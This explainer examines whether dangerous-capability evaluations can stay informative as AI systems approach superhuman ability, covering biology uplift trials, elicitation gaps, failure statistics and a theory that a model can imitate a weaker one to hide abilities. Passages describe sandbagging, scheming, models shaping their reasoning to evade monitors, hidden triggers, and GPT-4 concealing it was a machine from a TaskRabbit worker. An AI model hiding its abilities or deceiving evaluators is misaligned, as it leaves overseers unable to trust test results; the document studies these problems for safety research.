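# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations can stay informative for superhuman AI systems

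## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on new models, usually before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

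Dangerous-capability evaluations measure capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries. Developers study propensity, meaning what a system tends to do unasked, with other tests that they usually call alignment evaluations. A model with no harmful propensities can still be dangerous, because a perfectly obedient model would help a criminal who asked. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule of thumb that explains why capability is tested separately: a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its training has gone wrong.

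*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill, however impressive, as dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does very little for a lone amateur, who would still have no centrifuges, but it may help a state that already has a civilian nuclear programme quite a lot. Evaluators therefore need to specify an actor as well as a harm.

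### Where the practice came from

In early 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became the independent evaluator METR, access to GPT-4 before its release. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources on its own. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found it "ineffective" at this, but ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and the final version of the model. In the test's best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, and hid that it was a machine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) corrects the story by adding that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone.

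In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, proposed that developers test models for nine abilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and let the results govern training, release and security. Anthropic adopted this approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, both in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The companies also began running tests themselves. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini models in five risk areas, which *ANCHOR* (2026) lists as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By then OpenAI was running its own replication tasks, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on them over 100 trials.

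### One evaluation from start to finish

A biological test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how the parts of an evaluation fit together. Anthropic described the test in the model's April 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes on its testing of a new model.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm, and how. One of Anthropic's threat models, CB-1, covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. CB-1 is also a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" such people. A companion threat model, CB-2, covers novel weapons worse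 than anything in past experience.

Nobody can test for the dangerous ability directly, so evaluators test for a precursor, an ability the model would need first. Anthropic reasoned that a model cannot give significant help with a known weapon unless it can pull together the published science and give the kind of guidance a typical expert could. If that reasoning holds, a model without the precursor also lacks the dangerous ability.

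The precursor then needs a proxy task, a safe exercise that stands in for the real one. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was a difficult one, but its protocol was already in the scientific literature. How well such exercises predict real performance is an open problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks does not reliably carry over to real decisions, particularly where people and AI systems work together. This proxy is cautious in one respect, because if trained biologists cannot write a working protocol with the model's help, an undergraduate probably cannot either. But Anthropic stressed that a large gap would remain between a perfect written protocol and a successful experiment.

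Elicitation comes next. It covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training used to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look the same as ignorance in the score. It added search and research tools and gave each participant 16 hours. It also had the model attempt the task alone five times, with a wider set of tools, to see whether the human users were holding it back. A score therefore applies to a particular version of a model in a particular set-up, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls its operational context.

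Graders scored the protocols against a 96-point rubric containing 18 "critical-failure gates", which are mistakes that would each guarantee failure of the whole procedure.

A count of mistakes is hard to interpret without a reference level, and Anthropic used two. The first was a control group of six people who had only the internet. In an account of its earlier trials, Anthropic explained that the useful comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative to the model. The second was a fixed threshold. Anthropic would call the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. Meeting that threshold is more a warning sign than a sign of success, since a protocol with even one critical failure doesn't work.

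The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the control group. Ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The best protocol had two. The model working alone averaged 4.0, so the humans do not seem to have limited the results. The groups were small, and some of the differences are surely noise. For example, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in a previous trial, better than those using Opus 4.6, though they could spread the work over an extra day.

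The model missed the bar by a good margin. The last step is the decision, and Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards despite the score, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about the threshold, and that other evidence suggested the model could save even experts substantial time.

### Automated tasks, red teaming and uplift trials

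That other evidence came from tests in different formats. Automated tasks take the least effort to run. A program gives the model a problem and checks the answer, so a developer can repeat the test on many versions during training. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how good the help was. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts grade Mythos Preview from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The virology protocol test was a human uplift trial, which measures whether people do better with the model than without it. Such trials match the threat model most closely, but they are slow. Anthropic ran its trials and red teaming on an earlier snapshot of the model because there was no time to repeat them on the final one.

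Several of these tests bear on CB-1, and each had its own bar.

| Test of Mythos Preview | Format | Anthropic's bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Automated | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | Automated | Above 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | Automated | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.574 |
| DNA designs that evade screening by synthesis companies | Automated | Viable designs for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | Designs either assembled or evaded screening, not reliably both |
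| Expert red teaming | Red teaming | Median grade of 2 or more out of 4 | 2 |
| Virology protocol | Uplift trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 |

The results are mixed, partly because the thresholds differ greatly in difficulty. Experts averaged only 22% on the image questions, so beating them there is much less demanding than writing a protocol with almost no fatal mistakes.

The choice of proxy matters at least as much, as two trials with novices published in early 2026 illustrate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked entirely on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to carry out tasks that model making a virus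 from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The laboratory result does not rule out uplift. With nine successes in all, the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and people with models got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old. Still, the difference in the laboratory was much smaller than anyone would have expected from the computer-based trial alone.

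### From a result to a safety claim

Evaluators use test results either to rule a capability in, by concluding that a model has it, or to rule it out, by concluding that the model lacks it. Ruling out is much harder, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than inability. Under the versions of its policy in force before 2026, Anthropic sorted its evaluations by which of these conclusions they could support, though it has since put less weight on the distinction. Failing to rule a capability out can itself trigger action. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it switched on a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule the danger out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is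 not possible".

A successful rule-out supports an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define this strictly as inability "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from a control argument, that the system cannot cause the harm with safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument, that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers in 2024 largely relied on inability, often without spelling the argument out.

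An inability argument is a series of substitutions. "This model cannot help a novice build a weapon" becomes "biologists using this model cannot write a working protocol", which becomes "their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures". Only the last is a measurement. Each substitution depends on an assumption, for instance that the protocol is a fair stand-in for the weapon, or that the elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, listed such assumptions and concluded that many of them "cannot currently be well justified". They were more hopeful about misuse by people than about harm from systems acting on their own, because evaluators can at least study what malicious actors know and want.

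### Superhuman in some things first

A system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best human experts. A broadly superhuman system would do so at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many published comparisons use the lower standard of beating the average expert. On most of the public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge that Epoch AI examined, models scored below the human expert level in early 2023 and clearly above it two years later.

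Models surpass experts at some tasks before others, even within one field. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, scored 0.58 on the virology questions with images, more than twice the expert average. It also matched the top performers among 57 strong human candidates on a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Yet biologists who worked with it gave it a median grade of 2 out of 4 for uplift, because it rarely produced new ideas and made order-of-magnitude errors. Capabilities differ even more between fields. CSIS puts cyber capabilities well ahead of biological and nuclear ones, because cyber operations take place entirely on computers and training favours skills, such as coding, whose results are easy to check.

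In the virology trial, the testers still had advantages over the model. They knew what a correct protocol looked like because other scientists had published one, and they could name in advance 18 mistakes that would ruin it. They also had experts whose judgement was more reliable than the model's advice. Testers lose some of these advantages when the model is more capable than they are, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model may notice routes to harm that no human has thought of. But a program can check whether software has broken without being more capable than whatever broke it. Which steps of an evaluation, from the threat model to the decision, depend on the tester being at least as capable as the model?

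## Why a test can show an ability but not its absence

If a model breaks into a server during a test, it can break into servers. This holds even if the prompt was poor and the tester was a novice, as long as the model did not cheat or repeat a memorised solution. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have misread a badly worded task, run out of compute, lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, refused, been unlucky, or failed on purpose.

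Evaluators say that tests can establish a level of capability the model definitely reaches (a lower bound), but not a level it definitely does not exceed (an upper bound). An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability needs an upper bound. Tests of weak models have this limitation too, but a tester who is more capable than the model can often see why it failed and fix the cause.

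### What a failed test has to assume

Three of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list in *Declare and Justify* apply whenever an existing model fails a test: that the evaluators thought of all the important routes to harm, that the proxy tasks were valid, and that the elicitation was good enough. If the model succeeds, none of these assumptions is needed to conclude that it can do the tested task.

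The assumption about routes to harm can fail even in careful work. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. One premise was that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges this premise with the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The outage was an accident, but it required no stealth, only access to the right system and a failure of ordinary checks. A model could have that much access even if it failed every stealth test.

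Elicitation can fall far short of a model's real ability. Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, and they think the problem can't be solved as long as evaluators judge ability from behaviour. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack might also learn what it lacks from material it reads along the way.

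Evaluators may be able to get round this problem for misuse, because they only need to find the most that an attacker could draw out of the model, not its absolute maximum. If they are better at elicitation than any plausible attacker and the model still fails, that is strong evidence that an attacker couldn't elicit the ability either. Evaluators have advantages such as access to helpful-only models and the freedom to fine-tune. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a nation state may be better at elicitation in any case.

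A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use its abilities better than any human tester could. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning cannot close this gap for superhuman skills, because nobody has examples of them to train on. That seems too strong for skills whose results a program can check, such as writing working exploits, because a model can learn these by trial and error. The argument is more convincing for skills that only an expert could judge.

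### How far a failure should lower the estimate

When a model fails a test for an ability, people deciding whether to release it need to know how much that result should lower the estimated chance that it has the ability. They rarely need proof that it doesn't. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how often models that have the ability pass the test.

Suppose that no model without a certain dangerous ability can pass a test for it, and that evaluators think a new model has a 20% chance of having the ability. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have it. A test that detects 90% of those would miss 20. The 800 models without the ability would also fail, so 20 of the 820 failing models, or about 2.4%, would have it. If the test detected only 40%, 120 of the 920 failing models, or about 13%, would have the ability. If every model with the ability managed to hide it, all 1,000 would fail,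 and the chance that a failing model has the ability would still be 20%.

Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model has the ability, and let s be the share of models with the ability that the test catches. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p). For a failure to lower that chance from 20% to below 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of models with the ability.

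More tests help only if they miss models for different reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and each test detects the ability in 40% of the models that have it. If three tests find nothing and their misses are independent, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5%. If all three tests miss the same models, say because the testers never supplied a crucial tool, the chance falls only to 13%, the same as after one test.

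Evaluators seldom know the catch rate. Measuring it directly would require models already known to have the ability, and none exist for an ability that no earlier model had. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they weighed DeepMind's evidence. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison used in the arithmetic above. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less stealthy than the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They put no numbers on these judgements because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

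### What sixty failures prove

Evaluators usually run a test many times, and a run of failures lets them estimate an upper limit on the model's success rate. If a model succeeds on each try with probability p, it fails 60 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. So after 60 straight failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, recommends a shortcut from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without the event. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials on OpenAI's replication tasks, so the upper limit on its success rate there is about 3%.

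An upper limit of 5% on the success rate may not be reassuring. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker who could easily retry and recognise a success would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no successes.

The rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability of success, according to the textbook *Statistics for Business*. Sixty tries at one task, with one prompt and one set of tools, meet that condition fairly well, but the limit then holds only for that task, set-up and amount of effort. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% may have been an accurate measurement of the model without Naptime's scaffolding. More runs would have made the figure more precise but no closer to 71%.

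Classical test theory, which was designed for people, treats a score as true ability plus random error, φ = θ + ε, so the errors cancel over enough questions. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that AI models violate this assumption, because the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context all shift scores systematically. They write the score as θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε, where x is the wording, h the settings and c the context. Repeating a test in the same set-up averages away ε but not the other errors.

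A test can also miss a behaviour because the conditions that trigger it are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. If a fraction ε of test inputs trigger the behaviour, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random inputs to see it with probability 1 − η. For 95% confidence this is about 3/ε, which is the surgeons' rule rearranged. If the trigger occurs in one test input out of 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 inputs. With only 1,000, the tester has less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour, even though it could occur every day after release.

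Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's behaviour can depend on a trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find from the outside. This is a worst case, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such models.

### What the evaluator cannot perceive

Better elicitation and more varied tests would help with most of these problems. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) identifies a limit that these improvements would not remove, because it comes from what the evaluator can tell apart.

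In Mahran's worked example, a judge marks solutions to a problem but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning in a solution is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge can sort them into only ten groups (a partition), one for each answer. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour can depend only on differences the agent perceives. This judge must therefore treat a valid and a flawed solution alike if they give the same answer.

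The model under test also has a partition. Suppose it reads the reasoning as well as the answer, so that it draws every distinction the judge draws and more. It can then work out which of the judge's ten groups a solution belongs to, ignore everything else, and reply exactly as a model that reads only answers would. Mahran calls this emulation from above. The judge cannot tell the two models apart because their replies are identical.

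A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether they end in 8 or 3. The judge expects different replies, so the model gets at least one wrong. Responding to a difference requires perceiving it, although a model that perceives a difference can always ignore it. The judge is only certain to catch the model's shortfall if it tests both solutions, and testing every possible input isn't feasible for a real model.

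Together, the two results show that a test can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that passes everything the judge can mark can make at least the distinctions the judge can, and it may make any number of others. If a model fails, it may be weak or it may be imitating a weak model. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator, however perceptive, can detect it from behaviour alone. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated with the test.

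Harder questions don't help here, because they don't change what the judge can perceive. Adding a second judge that reads only the reasoning can help somewhat. Together, the two judges can tell valid solutions from flawed ones, so a cooperative model can demonstrate that it reads the reasoning. But a hiding model that keeps treating every solution as valid will fail on the flawed ones, just as a model that cannot read reasoning would, and the judges still can't tell the two models apart. Mahran also warns against treating failure as a sign of hiding. In the original example, doing so would mean accusing the honest model that confuses 3 with 8 and clearing the one that is hiding something.

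The proof shows that a perfect disguise exists, but not that an ordinary model could find it. The model would have to know how a weaker one would answer every question, including which mistakes it would make. In experiments so far, models that underperformed on purpose have often left traces, or have recovered the hidden ability after a little further training. The theorem covers only tests of a fixed model, so it does not apply to training, which changes the model. Mahran adds that testers will not necessarily detect a clumsy disguise, because it looks like some other honest model unless they know how honest models fail. But testers usually know something about that from earlier models and from the same model's results on related tasks.

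The theorems also concern discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but far from sufficient. A model that can copy its input word for word can tell all inputs apart, whether or not it understands any of them. Mahran accepts this. Nearly every language model can copy text, so nearly every one already counts as discriminating at least as finely as its evaluator, including many that are too weak to cause concern. The theorem therefore does not identify a threshold that models cross when they become superhuman. As models become more capable, they get better at carrying out the imitation, but the theory does not represent that ability.

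Mahran has shown that a catch rate of zero is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose that one able model in ten hides perfectly and that the test catches 90% of the rest. The overall catch rate is then 81%, and a failed test lowers the estimated chance that the model is able from 20% to 4.5%, rather than to the 2.4% it would reach if no models hid. Even a test that caught every able model that wasn't hiding could not lower the estimate below 2.4%. Failed tests are therefore still informative for models that probably aren't hiding anything, but better capability tests cannot make up for doubts about whether a model is cooperating.

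### Tests as an early warning

Although tests can't rule abilities out, they can be used to warn that models are approaching a threshold. A lower bound on ability may be enough for that if it stays close to the true level as models improve. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how closely the bound tracks the true level.

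In one model of dangerous-capability testing, all dangers lie on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. The true danger level of the best AI systems rises over time, but evaluators see only the highest level that some test has demonstrated. The sensitivity r(y) represents the quality of the tests at each level y. If the true level is b, the chance that evaluators have seen nothing above level a is exp(−∫r(y)dy), integrated from a to b. Each well-tested stretch of the scale between a danger threshold and the true level therefore gives evaluators another chance to notice that the threshold has been crossed. For example, if the sensitivity is a constant 0.5 and the true level is five units above the threshold, the probability that evaluators have missed the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

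Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and set the danger threshold at level 5. They then made the sensitivity of both drop sharply above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

| Coverage of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing, more sensitive tests | Chance of missing the crossing, less sensitive tests |
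|---|---|---|
| Even up to level 10 | Close to zero | Just under 10% |
| Collapses above level 6 | About 10% | 40% |
| Collapses above level 6, with a threshold higher than that | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The last row is the worrying one for superhuman systems. Once the threshold lies beyond the range that the tests cover well, their quality within that range hardly matters.

If evaluators put all their effort into tests beyond the threshold, they lose track of the trend and are surprised when a system crosses the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also recommend starting early, because a late start means building more tests in less time, with less knowledge of how fast the danger is growing. In their simulations, competition between developers produces roughly the wrong pattern. Generous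 early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but investment dries up just as systems become too capable for the tests.

This advice relies on dangers arriving in some order, and Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical that they will. An early warning requires a precursor ability that appears far enough ahead of the dangerous one to allow at least one round of testing in between. If a single advance produces both at once, there is no warning. If the danger is a misaligned model that acts on its own, a test at the end of training may come too late, since the model could already have caused harm during training or internal use.

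Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their model has no false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity. They also expect tests to become less sensitive if systems learn to underperform on them, in which case systems could appear to be getting safer while becoming more dangerous. Test sensitivity is a basic input to the model, but they found it too difficult to infer from the results reported in published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another independent evaluator.

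## Elicitation: how much ability a test fails to draw out

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test drew out of a model and the most that anyone could draw out. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because the maximum is unknown. But evaluators can change one part of the set-up, such as the tools or the computing budget, and see how far the score rises. If it rises by ten points, the original test missed at least ten points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes the elicitation behind it.

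In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, including better prompts, tools and scaffolding. They converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have since trained some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models themselves, so the 2023 figures are of little use for estimating what a tester would gain today.

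*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety policies and checks whether developers justify the claim that their elicitation matches what attackers could manage. One framework scored 75% for tying elicitation effort to attackers' resources, and missed full marks partly because the developer never specified those resources.

### Prompts and scaffolds

Sometimes a prompt helps just by keeping the model working. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn 41 known bugs in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks, with credit for the steps along the way. In one version, the test software prompts the model to submit what it has after fifty turns without a submission, to concentrate on its best lead when three-quarters of its turns are gone, and to continue if it stops early.

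With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained some control over the engine's memory on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 bugs to 8, though technical failures also cut short about three times as many of its runs. Coaching made little difference for Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, which went from 35 bugs to 37 at this stage and from 18 to 16 for full control. Lee and Brumley treat the uncoached scores as the main result, because coaching partly measures how well a model follows instructions. That makes sense for comparing models, but an attacker would use whichever prompt worked best, so the higher score is the better guide to danger.

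Anthropic tried a simpler intervention when it ran ExploitBench on Claude Mythos 5.1, automatically prompting the model to keep trying if it gave up before its turns ran out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the benchmark's 16 steps, a gain of about 7%.

Scaffolds have produced some very large gains. Naptime, for example, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100% when the model had several attempts, but the starting point was poor. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether a good commercial scaffold beats a plain one. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. METR measured it for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees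 the result and acts again. It also measured it for GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

Neither commercial product was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. One likely reason is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

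Codex did help on ExploitBench. With it, GPT-5.5 gained some control over the engine's memory on 20 bugs, compared with 13 in the standard set-up, at about a fifth of the cost per run. It also took full control on one bug, which it never did in the standard set-up. How much a scaffold helps therefore depends on the task and the model, so a tester has to try several scaffolds.

If evaluators keep adjusting the set-up until the test score peaks, part of the gain comes from fitting those particular questions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR avoids this. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then run a separate, larger test set, with six attempts at each task. Afterwards they check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. This gives a fair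 estimate of how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. It may still understate the danger from someone who spends weeks adapting the set-up to a single target, since that person has no reason to set tasks aside for a fair test.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Most evaluations cap the number of tokens a model may use, mainly to control costs. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much this matters for cyber tasks, using the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. For one model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

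A fixed token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

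These budgets are affordable for a single attack. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady progress requires exponentially more tokens. An evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each, while an attacker may care about only one target.

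More tokens do not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They measured the effects of raising the token budget, letting a model submit new answers in the same run, and splitting one budget among ten separate attempts. The gains below are averages across models, in percentage points.

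| Benchmark | Budget raised above the usual level | Repeated submissions | Ten separate attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |

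Larger budgets helped only a little on the two software benchmarks, partly because evaluators already use generous budgets there. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems and vary widely between models. Still, no single technique works best on every benchmark, and a tester who tried only larger budgets would have missed nearly all the improvement on HealthBench.

The figures for repeated attempts probably overstate what a user would get, because they count a success if any answer is right, even when the model can't identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback and scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench. Resubmission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A hacker gets such feedback automatically,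 because an attack on a server either works or fails, but someone choosing between ten protocols for making a virus would have to test them in a laboratory.

### Fine-tuning and helpful-only models

Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that prompts leave hidden, including ones a model withholds on purpose. An experiment that METR reported in April 2026 tested how well models can control their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that can shape it at will is harder to monitor. METR's *Notes* report that fine-tuning four models on small sets of examples raised their average success at following instructions about their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8%, on kinds of task absent from the training. That rate is still low, but it is about three times what a tester would have found with prompts alone.

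Further training is more commonly used to remove refusals. This becomes more important as models improve, at least in the two families of open-weight models (models anyone can download and modify) that *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the difference in dangerous ability between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size. The paper measured dangerous ability indirectly, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones.

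Developers of closed models test helpful-only versions for the same reason, but these can differ from the released model in more than their refusals. The one that Anthropic used for its human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier stage of training. It still refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks. Experts who worked with it also found that it showed weak judgement and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic saw the same faults in the final model but suspected that they were worse in the helpful-only one. It judged that its conclusions still held, with modestly less confidence. Anthropic had partly relied on those weaknesses to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, so if the helpful-only version was worse at science than the released model, the tests were biased towards that conclusion.

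### Skilled users

When people work with a model in a test, their skill affects how much of its ability the test draws out. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added to its red teaming a group of its own research fellows with backgrounds in science and engineering, who tried to design a new or enhanced biological agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows reported that they had to draw on their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

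A tabletop exercise that Anthropic ran with the consultancy Frontier Design Group had more mixed results. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast, a crop disease. Two teams had a plant pathologist and three had a general microbiologist. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. The best team with a microbiologist beat one of the plant pathologists' teams on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation.

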